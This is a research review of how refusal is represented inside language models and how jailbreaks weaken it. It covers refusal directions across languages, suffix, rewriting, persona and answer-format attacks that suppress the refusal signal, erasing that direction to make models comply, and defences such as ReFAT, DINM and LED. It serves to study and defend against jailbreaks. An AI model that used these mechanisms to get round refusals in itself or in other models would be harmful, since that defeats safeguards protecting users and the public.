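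The 11 category vectors did much worse on this test. Erasing any one of them from Gemma stopped at most 14% of its refusals, and for most categories fewer than 2%. Yet adding the same vectors had made Gemma refuse almost everything. Many vectors can make a model refuse even though its refusals don't normally depend on them, so counting the vectors that induce refusal will overstate the number of mechanisms.

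Vectors made from a mixture of all 11 categories did better, though the choice of prompts mattered a lot. Over five samples in Gemma, they stopped 46% of refusals on average and 74% at best. The paper's main table gives 81% for the mixed vector, but according to its appendix, that figure came from choosing prompts more selectively.

### A shared core of features

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* uses sparse autoencoders to explain why different vectors have similar effects. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, which here contains 16,384 features. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as requests to transcribe audio.

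For each category, the researchers ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 features appeared on all 11 lists. Some of the others were more specialised, for requests such as exact predictions of the future or translation into unsupported languages.

This suggests that the category vectors combine largely the same features in different proportions. However, the overlap may be inflated. Only a few of a sparse autoencoder's features are active at any one token, so many of the 1,000 places in each list may have gone to features that hardly distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. If the same weak features filled the bottom of every list, the lists would overlap more.

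The researchers also steered the models with vectors made from only each category's top ten features. Refusal and over-refusal generally rose together in Gemma, as they had with the original vectors, while randomly chosen features had a much weaker effect. This is better evidence that the top features influence refusal, but it does not show how many of them the categories share.

Together, these experiments suggest that models have many directions that can induce refusal, that these largely feed into a common decision about whether to refuse, and that the differences between them affect the reason the model gives. But Wollschläger's results suggest that the common decision has several partly independent inputs. The steering results can't settle this, because independent inputs to the same decision would also look like a single control when researchers add them one at a time.

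### Does the direction carry over between languages?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated the prompts used by Arditi's group from English into 13 other languages. Without intervention, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.9% of the harmful prompts in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Erasing the English refusal vector made all the models they tested comply with harmful prompts far more often in every language. Vectors computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, generally raising compliance to around 90% or more.

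A model that reliably refuses harmful requests in two languages seems to use much the same direction for both. Wang and colleagues found that the refusal vectors for different languages were roughly parallel, but that the models separated harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. A model can therefore answer a translated request because the request activates the refusal direction too weakly, even though the direction still works.

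Yoruba was the only language in their set in which the models answered most harmful prompts. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) also tested Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. Adding the English refusal vector cut compliance from 25% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik.

The transfer in the other direction was just as uneven. Erasing the Belarusian vector made the model answer 93% of harmful English prompts, up from the usual 5%, while erasing the Bashkir vector raised the rate only to 6%. The model refused only about 12% of harmful Bashkir prompts to begin with, so the difference between harmful and harmless Bashkir prompts may have contained very little refusal. The result therefore need not mean that Bashkir has its own refusal direction. Ivanova tested a single model, and it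 would be useful to repeat the experiment on others.

*Minionese* tests whether whole cones transfer across languages. It covers 18 languages in four tiers, from well-resourced ones such as English and Spanish to poorly resourced ones such as Yoruba and Guaraní. The researchers fitted five directions for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, and measured the margin by which each direction separated harmful from harmless prompts. In Qwen, the first direction had a margin of 9.7 in English and an average of 5.3 in the other languages. The second averaged -0.9 outside English, so it tended to put the prompts on the wrong sides. In the lowest tier, even the first direction had a margin near zero in all three models.

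The paper concludes that refusal across languages is effectively one-dimensional. The fitting procedure somewhat favoured this result, since it started from a difference-in-means and penalised any direction that separated harmful from harmless English prompts better than the one before it. But it also rewarded every direction for separating prompts in other languages, and the later ones still failed to. The more serious limitation is that the researchers fitted the cone to stored activations and never added or erased its directions, so their results show which directions distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but not which of them control refusal.

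### Strengthening only one vector

Someone editing a model to refuse more jailbreaks does not have to find and strengthen all of these vectors, because adding almost any of them induces refusal. The choice still matters, because a vector from incomplete requests could make the model respond to a dangerous question by asking for more context, which invites the user to try again. The difference-in-means may not be the best choice either. In Gemma 2 2B, the vector that Wollschläger and colleagues found by gradient search balanced refusing harmful requests against avoiding over-refusal at least as well as the difference-in-means did at every strength they tried.

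How an edit strengthens the refusal direction matters most in languages where that direction is weak. Suppose harmful requests have 4 units of it in English and 0.5 in Bashkir, and harmless requests have none. Doubling the amount raises the harmful requests to 8 and 1, which would do little for Bashkir. Adding 4 units to every request raises the harmful ones to 8 and 4.5, but it also gives harmless requests 4 units, as much as harmful English requests had before the edit. Ivanova added a fixed vector this way, and the model still answered over 40% of the harmful prompts in Bashkir and Tajik. *Minionese* argues that for the least-resourced languages, developers need to improve how the model detects harm, because strengthening the refusal direction takes effect after detection, which is too late.

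If refusal has several independent inputs, strengthening one might compensate when a jailbreak suppresses the others. However, an attacker could then target the strengthened direction, since the suffix experiment showed that an optimised prompt can target a chosen direction.

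## What do jailbreak prompts do to the refusal direction?

In the models tested so far, most successful jailbreaks reduce activation along the refusal direction, often while the model still represents the request as harmful. The first evidence came from one suffix on one small model, and later evidence comes from several open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

### One suffix in one small model

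Arditi and colleagues studied a single optimised suffix that made Qwen 1.8B Chat answer harmful requests. The model dates from 2023 and is the smallest of the 13 they studied. They took 128 harmful requests that the model normally refuses and ran each one alone, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The random suffixes were a control, since any nonsense after a request might affect the model's response. For comparison, they also ran 128 harmless requests.

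They then measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the last token before the answer. It was high for the plain harmful requests and stayed high with a random suffix. With the optimised suffix, it fell to about the level of the harmless requests.

To see how this happened, the researchers looked at individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. Each head takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. They found that the suffix sharply reduced the contribution of the eight heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction. These heads usually attend to the request, but with the optimised suffix they attended to the suffix instead. A head's weights add up to one, so more weight on the suffix leaves less for other tokens. If the suffix cut a head's weight on the request from 80% to 20%, the head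 would pass on only a quarter as much information about the harmful content.

Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is very narrow, because they tested one suffix on one model. They also didn't force the heads to attend to the request again to see whether refusal returned, so the experiment shows that the attention and the refusal signal changed together, but not that one change caused the other. We can also learn little from it about role play or rewriting, which don't add a string of nonsense to the request.

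### Four attacks on three larger models

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, tested the idea more widely on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, chat models from 2023 and 2024. They used GCG suffixes, PAIR rewriting, AutoDAN, and a fixed set of jailbreak templates that people had written by hand. For each attack $A$, they kept the prompts that succeeded and computed the average change in the model's activations:

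$$s_A^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} h^{(l)}(A(x)) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} h^{(l)}(x)$$

Here $x$ is one of the $n$ original requests and $A(x)$ is its jailbroken version. All four attacks moved the activations away from the refusal direction. The shift matched the reverse of the refusal direction much more closely than it matched a random direction, and this match appeared in all but the earliest layers.

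The researchers then restored the refusal signal while the model processed successful jailbreak prompts by resetting the component along the refusal direction to its average for plain harmful requests. In a two-number example where the first number is refusal, a jailbroken request at (1, 6) would move to (4, 6). Restoring the signal made all four attacks far less successful.

The intervention is stronger evidence than the similarity alone, but it is still ambiguous because a strong refusal signal can make a model decline almost anything. Restoring the signal might therefore also defeat an attack that had worked in some other way. Yu and colleagues found little general damage, as Llama-3-8B's score on MT-Bench, a test of written answers, fell only from 7.24 to 7.07. However, this check did not use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, where excessive refusal would be most likely to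 appear.

### Training a model without its refusal signal

If jailbreaks work by suppressing one direction, a model that can refuse without it should be harder to jailbreak. Yu and colleagues' method, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), is based on this idea. They trained each model on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless conversations, plus 150 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. On about half of the passes through harmful requests, they removed the refusal direction from the activations in roughly the last three-quarters of the layers. The training loss was

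$$\mathcal{L} = -p\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid x, H - R)\big] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid x, H)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid x, H)\big]$$

where $f_\theta$ is the probability of the target answer $y$ to request $x$, $H$ stands for the activations, $R$ for the refusal direction at each layer, and $p$ is 0.5. The first term rewards the model for refusing when its usual signal is missing, which it can do only by using other evidence of harm. The second term preserves ordinary refusals, and the third preserves helpful answers.

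Training changes the model's activations, so the researchers recomputed the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. After training, the model runs with nothing removed. The researchers then attacked it with 400 harmful requests and averaged the verdicts of three judge models. The last row of the table gives the results when an attacker with access to the model suppresses the direction.

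| Attack success, before → after ReFAT | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | 27.1% → 13.3% | 63.5% → 16.6% | 61.4% → 11.6% |
| PAIR rewriting | 29.9% → 11.5% | 69.7% → 21.8% | 38.4% → 8.8% |
| AutoDAN | 2.1% → 0.9% | 77.4% → 28.5% | 13.0% → 6.5% |
| Handwritten templates | 7.1% → 5.5% | 72.9% → 6.5% | 26.2% → 9.9% |
| Suppressing the direction | 53.3% → 10.4% | 85.6% → 21.1% | 92.8% → 18.8% |

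Training on the same examples without removing the direction hardly helped against GCG, which still succeeded 28.3%, 57.5% and 54.7% of the time. So removing the direction made a large difference against GCG, but it made none against the handwritten templates on Gemma, which succeeded 9.9% of the time after either kind of training.

ReFAT caused little over-refusal. Llama-3-8B answered 97.6% of harmless XSTest prompts after ReFAT, compared with 97.2% before. Mistral-7B's rate fell from 92.4% to 88.4%, but it fell by the same amount when the researchers trained the model without removing the refusal direction.

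The improvement fits the theory that jailbreaks suppress refusal, but methods that don't use the refusal direction produced similar gains. Two such methods, which search for damaging changes to the activations or inputs, reduced GCG's success on Llama-3-8B to 9.1% and 11.8%, slightly below ReFAT's 13.3%. ReFAT's main advantages were that it needed little compute and resisted direct suppression of the refusal direction.

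Some GCG prompts still worked on the trained Llama model. Yu and colleagues noticed that these prompts often made the model answer in another language or in very colloquial English. The prompts they had used to compute the refusal direction contained little of either, and they suggested using a more varied set.

### Does the model still recognise harm?

These results seem to conflict with Zou and colleagues' 2023 finding that a harmfulness vector in Vicuna-13B still classified requests with over 90% accuracy when an optimised suffix was added. If the suffix makes a harmful request look harmless to the model, the classifier should fail.

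Part of the conflict may come from using classification accuracy, which doesn't show how strong a signal is. If the signal falls from 4 to 2 for harmful requests and stays near 0 for harmless ones, a classifier with a threshold of 1 will still separate them perfectly. The two research groups also used different models and suffixes. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes another explanation, that the groups measured different things.

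The researchers examined Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, immediately before the model's answer. Both positions can draw on the whole request, but the template tokens seem to matter for refusal in particular. Removing them lowered Llama-3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%, with smaller falls in the other two models.

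The model's activations mainly reflect harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the template. The most informative cases are the model's mistakes, when it answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model answered mostly had activations close to those of other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused were close to other harmless ones. At the end of the template, the activations instead grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

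Zhao and colleagues computed a difference-in-means at each position to get a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. The two directions had an average similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama-2. Adding either one to harmless requests could make Llama-3 refuse them, at rates of up to 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

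To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different causal effects, researchers asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. The model normally answers "No" for a harmless request. Adding the harmfulness direction changed this answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a harmful request, the model normally answers "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed this answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

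This shows fairly clearly that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of harm. It is less conclusive about the refusal direction, which may also make the model more likely to say "No" than "Certainly", regardless of its judgement. Subtracting the refusal direction on harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", which is consistent with this. Such an effect on word choice could have hidden a change in the model's judgement by cancelling it out.

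### How often recognition survives

Zhao and colleagues also built a detector from the activations at the end of the request. It labels a request harmful if its activations are closer on average to those of typical harmful requests than to those of harmless ones. The table gives the detection rate for harmful requests that the models answered.

| Model | Optimised suffix | Persuasion | Jailbreak template | No jailbreak |
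|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0% | 41.6% | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama-3 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100.0% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0% | 75.0% | 53.5% | 54.6% |

The detector correctly labelled between 78.5% and 100% of the harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, so it doesn't simply label everything harmful. However, its reference set included extra examples chosen to improve its accuracy, and it can fail on unfamiliar kinds of request.

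The results largely resolve the conflict for suffixes. The model still represents the request as harmful, as Zou and colleagues found, but the refusal signal is weak by the end of the template, where Arditi and colleagues measured it. Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the test on Vicuna-13B or Qwen 1.8B, so differences between the models could still explain some of the conflict.

The explanation doesn't apply to every jailbreak. Persuasion, which rephrases a request to give the model a reason to help, often made the request look harmless as well. The detector also missed many of the harmful requests that Llama-3 and Qwen2 answered without any jailbreak. In those cases, the models may have failed to recognise the harm.

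### Three jailbreaks with three different effects

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found mixed results in newer models. In *HARC*, they measured the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, both from 2024, under three kinds of successful jailbreak. In a late layer of the Llama model, a persona prompt suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. Rewriting the request with PAIR lowered the harmfulness signal while the refusal direction remained active. Disguising the request as a programming task suppressed both.

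The PAIR result is hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' finding that PAIR moves activations away from refusal. The groups used different models and layers, and perhaps different token positions. Yu and colleagues say they used the last token of the user's turn. If that token comes before the template tokens, their vector might mostly track harmfulness, which PAIR does lower in the newer experiment. However, Zhao and colleagues interpret the token position Yu used as the last token of the whole input.

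In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are most similar around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular by layer 27. Arditi and colleagues took their vector for the earlier Llama-3 8B from layer 12, so it may well combine recognition of harm with the decision to refuse.

Chua and colleagues then measured the harmfulness signal while the model was writing its answer. The signal reappeared under all three jailbreaks, though more weakly for the programming disguise. This is somewhat expected, because by then the model is processing its own harmful text. They also measured each attack at the token where the signals peaked, which makes the recovery look as strong as possible. Still, the model has some internal evidence of harm during the answer that it lacked at the start.

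### What the layers predict during an attack

Another way to follow a jailbreak is to ask which word each layer would predict if it were the last. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, did this for Llama-2 7B and Mistral-7B. They applied the model's final decoding step to the activations at earlier layers and calculated a toxic score:

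$$T(h_l) = \frac{v_l(t_{\text{toxic}})}{\max v_l}$$

Here $t_{\text{toxic}}$ is the token the model produced under attack, $v_l(t_{\text{toxic}})$ is its score at layer $l$, and $\max v_l$ is the highest score of any token at that layer. If a layer gives "Sorry" 0.6 and "Sure" 0.4, and the model eventually answers "Sure", the toxic score is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67.

Across 100 jailbreak prompts, several of the last layers strongly favoured the harmful answer. But some layers still gave refusal words a relatively high probability, so a jailbreak can change the final answer without changing what every layer predicts. The paper uses this result to choose which layers to correct with its defence, a form of layer-restricted fine-tuning.

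The decoding step is designed for activations from the final layer and may be inaccurate for those from earlier layers. A high probability of "Sorry" in the middle of the model therefore suggests that some tendency to refuse remains, but it doesn't show that this tendency could control the answer.

### How an answer format changes refusal

An instruction about the form of an answer can also suppress refusal, even when the request is not disguised. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama-3.1-8B refused many of the open-ended questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones.

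The main reason was the instruction to reply with only a letter, not the choices themselves. On questions that the model usually refused in open-ended form, the probability that it would begin with "I", as in "I cannot", was about 0.5 when it saw the choices without instructions and about 0.05 when it was also told to reply with only a letter. Three wordings of the instruction had similar effects.

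The researchers also decoded the layers, but trained a small translator for each layer so that the final decoding step could read its activations. With open questions, the probability of refusal grew gradually from about layer 11. In the multiple-choice format, the model settled on a letter between layers 15 and 18, and refusal never developed. At layer 11, the similarity to the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for open questions that the model usually refused, but less than 0.04 for the same questions in multiple-choice form. Ordinary harmless prompts scored about 0.03.

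Disabling the ten attention heads that most promoted the answer letters raised the probability of refusal from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while disabling random heads had little effect. Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that choosing a letter competes with refusal. That can only be part of the explanation, because the refusal direction was already weak at layer 11, and these heads, in roughly layers 24 to 31, cannot affect earlier layers while the model processes the prompt. The results for Qwen3-8B were also much weaker, and disabling the heads did not restore refusal.

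The study fits the older explanation that jailbreaks make instruction-following conflict with safety. It also suggests caution about multiple-choice safety tests, since a model may answer a question in that format that it would refuse in a conversation.

### Amplify refusal or connect it to harm?

An edit could try to strengthen the refusal signal that a jailbreak has weakened. Yu and colleagues' restoration experiment suggests that this can work if the edit strengthens the signal enough. Multiplying the signal does little if a suffix has left almost none, while adding a fixed amount also affects harmless requests. The same trade-off applies to Bashkir and Tajik.

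The alternative is to make refusal depend more reliably on the model's recognition of harm. Zou and colleagues' conditional steering gave an early indication that this could help: it raised Vicuna's refusals under a handwritten jailbreak from 65% to 84%. Chua and colleagues built the connection into the weights by fine-tuning. For harmful requests, part of their training loss is

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

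where $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the similarities of the activations to the harmfulness and refusal directions, and $m$ is the level that both should reach. Suppose that $m$ is 0.5 and a request has 0.6 for harmfulness but only 0.1 for refusal. The loss is then 0.4, all of it from the missing refusal signal. For harmless requests, a similar term penalises either signal if it rises above zero.

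The method reduced average attack success by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen-2.5-7B, with less over-refusal than the original models. But the formula rewards the two signals separately, so it connects them only indirectly. The training also included written refusals as targets, which may explain some of the improvement.

Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied much more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. An edit of this kind built from requests about malware might therefore miss requests about harassment, even if the same refusal direction would work for both.

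It also doesn't work when the model fails to recognise the harm in the prompt. Chua and colleagues therefore applied the same loss to the first 32 tokens of the answer, so that the model could learn to stop after it had begun to comply.

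## Can retraining a few chosen layers make a model resist jailbreaks?

In published tests on Llama-2 7B and Mistral-7B, two small models from 2023, retraining a few layers stopped most jailbreak prompts. The two main methods, DINM and LED, date from 2024 and fine-tune only selected layers. Their developers reported these success rates, which may not carry over to current models because the tested models are now several generations old. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right layers.

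### Training one matrix on one example

Wang, Zhang and colleagues developed DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring), which edits a model using a single example. The example consists of a harmful question inside a jailbreak prompt, an unsafe answer, and a safe answer that declines the request.

They first choose a layer. The model processes the prompt once with the safe answer and once with the unsafe one, and the researchers pick the layer where the two sets of activations are furthest apart:

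$$l^* = \arg\max_l \left\lVert h_{\text{safe}}^{(l)} - h_{\text{unsafe}}^{(l)} \right\rVert_2$$

Suppose again that an activation had only two numbers. If the safe and unsafe answers produce (2, 1) and (2, 4) at layer 10, the distance is 3. If they produce (5, 1) and (1, 4) at layer 20, the distance is 5, so DINM would edit layer 20.

This is much quicker than ROME's search for a fact, but it is weaker evidence that the chosen layer matters. An apology and a set of instructions are different texts, so their activations will differ even in layers that don't affect whether the model refuses. Activations also tend to grow as more blocks add to the residual stream, so comparing raw distances favours later layers.

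The researchers then train the second matrix of the MLP block in that layer, the same kind of matrix that ROME changes. The loss has two parts:

$$L = -c \log P_{W'}(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x, s) + \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{W'}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{ord}}) \,\|\, P_{W}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{ord}})\big)$$

Here $W$ is the original matrix and $W'$ the edited one, $x$ is the jailbreak prompt, $s$ is a sentence about safety that DINM appends to it, $x_{\text{ord}}$ is an ordinary question, and $c$ sets the balance between the two parts. The first part, the edit loss, falls as the safe answer becomes more probable. The second compares the edited and original models' probabilities for each possible next word on the ordinary question. It is zero when the probabilities match and grows as they diverge. DINM needs only a few training steps.

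Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that DINM makes the weights themselves less toxic, while ordinary fine-tuning and preference training may only suppress the activations that reach the toxic weights. If they are right, a jailbreak that restores those activations should do less damage after DINM than after the other methods.

### The SafeEdit tests

They tested the method on SafeEdit, the benchmark they had built from harmful questions and 48 attack templates. It covers nine categories of unsafe content, such as bias, physical harm and illegal activities, and has 1,350 test cases. Each case supplies the example for one edit and four variations on it:

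- the same question without an attack template
- the same question in a different template
- a different question in the same template
- a different question in a different template.

A classifier judges whether each answer is safe, and the generalised defence rate is the average share of safe answers across the four variations. This rate rose from 43.51% to 86.74% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 47.30% to 96.84% in Mistral-7B.

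Results varied widely around this average, and the edit generalised better to new questions than to new attacks. After the edit, Llama-2 answered safely in 96.55% of cases with a new question in the same template, but in only 77.28% with the same question in a new template. Generalising to new attacks matters more for a defence, because developers can't know which attacks people will invent. Still, the figure for new templates was only 22.00% before the edit, so editing with a single example did help against templates the model had not seen.

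One example may have such a surprisingly large effect because the edit teaches the model what harmful requests have in common. The edit may instead make the model refuse more requests of every kind. The edited Mistral apologized in response to a question about the International Criminal Court, which suggests that this happens at least sometimes. The penalty on ordinary questions should limit the problem, but it covers only the questions used in training. A harmless request that sounds dangerous may be more like the jailbreak example than like any of those questions.

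The edits also made the model less fluent and worse at answering general-knowledge questions and summarising articles. Wang, Zhang and colleagues consider these losses limited. The loss of fluency deserves the most attention because Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) later found, in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, that some of DINM's apparent successes were only repetitive text.

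### The appended sentence and the separate edits

DINM appends its safety sentence to every query during training and testing, so the defended model has an extra instruction as well as edited weights. Comparing it with an original model that lacks the instruction would attribute their combined effect to the edit alone.

Tests of a different defence give a rough idea of what an instruction can do alone. In their 2024 paper on LED, Zhao and colleagues gave Mistral-7B a message asking for safe and ethical answers, without changing its weights. This cut the success rate of plain harmful requests from 64.8% to 3.3%. The message did much less against jailbreaks. The success rate fell from 85.0% to 53.8% for requests rewritten with PAIR, and from 100% to 84.8% for requests with optimised GCG suffixes.

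If DINM's sentence works similarly, it could account for most of the improvement on plain questions but only a small part of the improvement on jailbreaks. This comparison is loose because the two groups used different prompts and judges, and DINM's sentence comes after the attack, where it may have more influence. A cleaner test would run the original and edited models both with and without the sentence. Anyone who downloads the edited weights can also leave the sentence out, which limits who benefits from the defence.

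The other complication is that Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested each edit on its own. They edited the original model with one example, ran that example's tests, and restored the original weights before the next. The rate of 96.84% is therefore an average over many slightly different versions of Mistral. A developer would release one version and need it to resist every attack. One edit might be enough for that, but the average doesn't show how well the best or worst edit would do against the whole benchmark. Combining many edits could also make them interfere with each other, as happened when researchers applied MEMIT to one fact after another.

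### Finding safety layers by removing them

Zhao and colleagues took a different approach with layer-specific editing (LED). They agree that some layers promote harmful answers, but consider it impractical to remove all the harmful knowledge from them, because nobody can list every prompt that might bring it out. LED leaves those layers' weights unchanged and instead trains earlier layers to change the input those layers receive.

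To choose the layers to train, the researchers removed one or more consecutive layers from a model, up to half of them, and gave it a harmful request that it would normally refuse. If the shortened model answered, they counted the removed layers as candidates. After repeating this for many requests, they called the layers with the highest counts "safety layers".

The analysis covered Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, using 100 requests from AdvBench. In all four models, removing a few layers, mostly early ones, could make the model answer harmful requests that had no jailbreak attached. For Llama-2 7B, removing layers 3 to 5 was enough for some requests. The removal probably didn't just break the model, because a broken model should have produced nonsense, as happened in other cases, and the judge should have counted that as a failure.

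This result calls for caution, partly because there are about 400 ways to remove a run of layers from a 32-layer model, which gives the search many chances to find one that turns a refusal into an answer. The main text also describes stopping the search once the model gives a harmful answer. If the search starts from the first layers, this rule will favour early layers even when later ones matter just as much. The detailed algorithm has no such stop, so it isn't clear how much this affected the counts.

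The judge, GPT-4, also sometimes counted harmless answers as harmful. For example, with layers 7 to 11 removed, Llama-2 7B responded to a request about siphoning gasoline by advising the user to find a gas station and fill up a tank, and GPT-4 counted this as harmful.

Another difficulty is that Mistral and Vicuna often answer harmful requests even without a jailbreak, so the researchers added the message asking for safe answers to make them refuse. Removing a layer might then stop a refusal because the model no longer uses the message properly, which would tell us little about how it recognises harm.

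### Training early layers to change late ones

The next step is to find the late layers that favour harmful answers. Zhao and colleagues ran 500 successful jailbreak prompts and calculated each layer's toxic score, their measure of how strongly the layer favours the harmful answer. In the main text, they say they target layers with an average toxic score above 0.5. Their algorithm instead targets layers in which the highest-scoring refusal word scores less than half as much as the highest-scoring word overall.

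These rules can give different results. Suppose a layer gives "Sure" 0.5 and "Sorry" 0.4, and the model eventually answers "Sure". The toxic score is 1, so the first rule selects the layer. The second rule does not, because "Sorry" scores 80% as much as "Sure". In practice, the researchers used the last three layers of both test models (29, 30 and 31).

They then trained the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. For each target layer $t$, the loss is

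$$L_{\text{edit}} = -\log P(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x_{\text{harm}}, h_t)$$

where $x_{\text{harm}}$ is the request, $y_{\text{safe}}$ the refusal, and $h_t$ the activations at layer $t$, decoded as if that layer were the last. Suppose that layer 29 gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.1. The loss for that word is about 2.3, and it falls to about 0.2 if training raises the probability to 0.8. Gradient descent can change only the weights of the chosen earlier layers, so these have to learn to send layer 29 activations that it will turn into a refusal.

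The researchers trained layers 2 to 6 and 13 to 15 in Mistral-7B, and layers 4 to 6 and 13 to 15 in Llama-2 7B. They chose the early layers based on the removal test. They added the middle layers, which had contributed little to refusal, to involve more of the model in the defence.

The training data came from 200 harmful requests, none of them jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues had already used 500 adversarial examples to find the target layers, so their claim that LED needs none is true only of this final step. Unlike DINM's loss, LED's has no term for harmless requests, so it does not directly discourage the model from refusing too much.

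### Results against five attacks

The researchers tested five kinds of jailbreak. GCG suffixes, PAIR rewriting and AutoDAN appear in earlier sections. The other two are GPTFuzzer, which uses a language model to vary handwritten templates, and DeepInception, which hides the request in a fictional scene. For comparison, they trained Mistral on the same data with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices instead of the full ones. They also tested SafeDecoding, which makes the wording of refusals more probable while the model writes.

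| Attack success | Mistral-7B, no defence | LoRA | SafeDecoding | LED | Llama-2 7B, no defence | LED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 64.8% | 32.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 100% | 34.2% | 14.6% | 10.9% | 43.3% | 0% |
| PAIR | 85.0% | 34.6% | 18.6% | 8.1% | 2.1% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 58.8% | 12.5% | 11.2% | 26.5% | 0% |
| GPTFuzzer | 100% | 39.6% | 15.0% | 13.4% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
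| DeepInception | 100% | 71.0% | 18.5% | 13.1% | 8.7% | 0.9% |

LED reduced the success rate of every attack to below 14% on Mistral and below 1% on Llama-2. Llama-2 already refused all the plain requests, so LED must have done more than supply missing safety training. Mistral answered most of the plain requests, so supplying that training could be a large part of LED's effect on it.

Zhao and colleagues say that LED consistently outperformed the other defences, which is nearly right. When Mistral was asked to check its own answers for harm, AutoDAN succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 11.2% under LED, and a filter for unnatural text blocked every GCG suffix. But the self-check still let through 60.3% of DeepInception attacks, and the filter had no effect on any attack except GCG.

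LED also did little measurable harm to the models' usefulness. On MT-Bench, Mistral fell from 7.26 to 7.08 and Llama-2 from 6.55 to 6.48. SafeDecoding lowered the scores more, to 6.89 and 5.99. On Just-Eval, another test of answer quality, LED lowered Mistral's average from 3.44 to 3.28. The depth of its answers dropped the most, from 2.65 to 2.36. Neither test focuses on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

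The researchers also prompted the edited Mistral to judge whether answers were harmful, and it did better than the original model under all the attacks. This may mean that LED improved the model's ability to recognise harm, which would be more valuable than a stronger tendency to refuse. However, a model that had become more likely to label any answer harmful would also score better on this test, so we would need to know how often it labelled harmless answers as harmful.

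### Is LED better than ordinary fine-tuning?

LoRA used the same data as LED, but its attack success rates on Mistral were three to five times higher, which suggests that LED's extra steps are worthwhile.

The LoRA result is suspiciously weak, though. After training on harmful requests paired with refusals, Mistral still answered 32.1% of plain harmful requests. Ordinary safety training usually does much better, even when refusals make up only a modest share of the training data. The LoRA run may have been too short or used too little data for a fair comparison. Zhao and colleagues found that LoRA did much better with a larger dataset, although it still fell short of LED. Their results suggest that LED needs less data, but they don't show how large its advantage would be over well-tuned ordinary training.

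Restricting LoRA to the safety layers didn't help much either, except against GPTFuzzer. If refusal depended mainly on these layers, training them alone should have worked better. The researchers suggest that LED does better because it trains several late layers to produce refusals, while LoRA trains only the final output. This is plausible, because a refusal that appears in three layers may be harder for a jailbreak to overturn. But LED also changes full weight matrices, while LoRA adds small ones. The researchers never ran LED with the final layer as its only target, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

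### Are the early layers special?

Zhao and colleagues did vary the layers that they trained in Mistral, which allows a more direct test of their claim about early layers.

| Layers trained in Mistral-7B | PAIR | AutoDAN | GPTFuzzer | DeepInception | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7.26 |
| 4 | 12.3% | 17.7% | 13.3% | 39.9% | 6.94 |
| 13 | 19.0% | 24.8% | 15.0% | 43.0% | 7.13 |
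| 26 | 78.4% | 78.8% | 93.6% | 96.2% | 7.04 |
| 2 to 9 | 5.0% | 6.5% | 9.4% | 13.4% | 6.64 |
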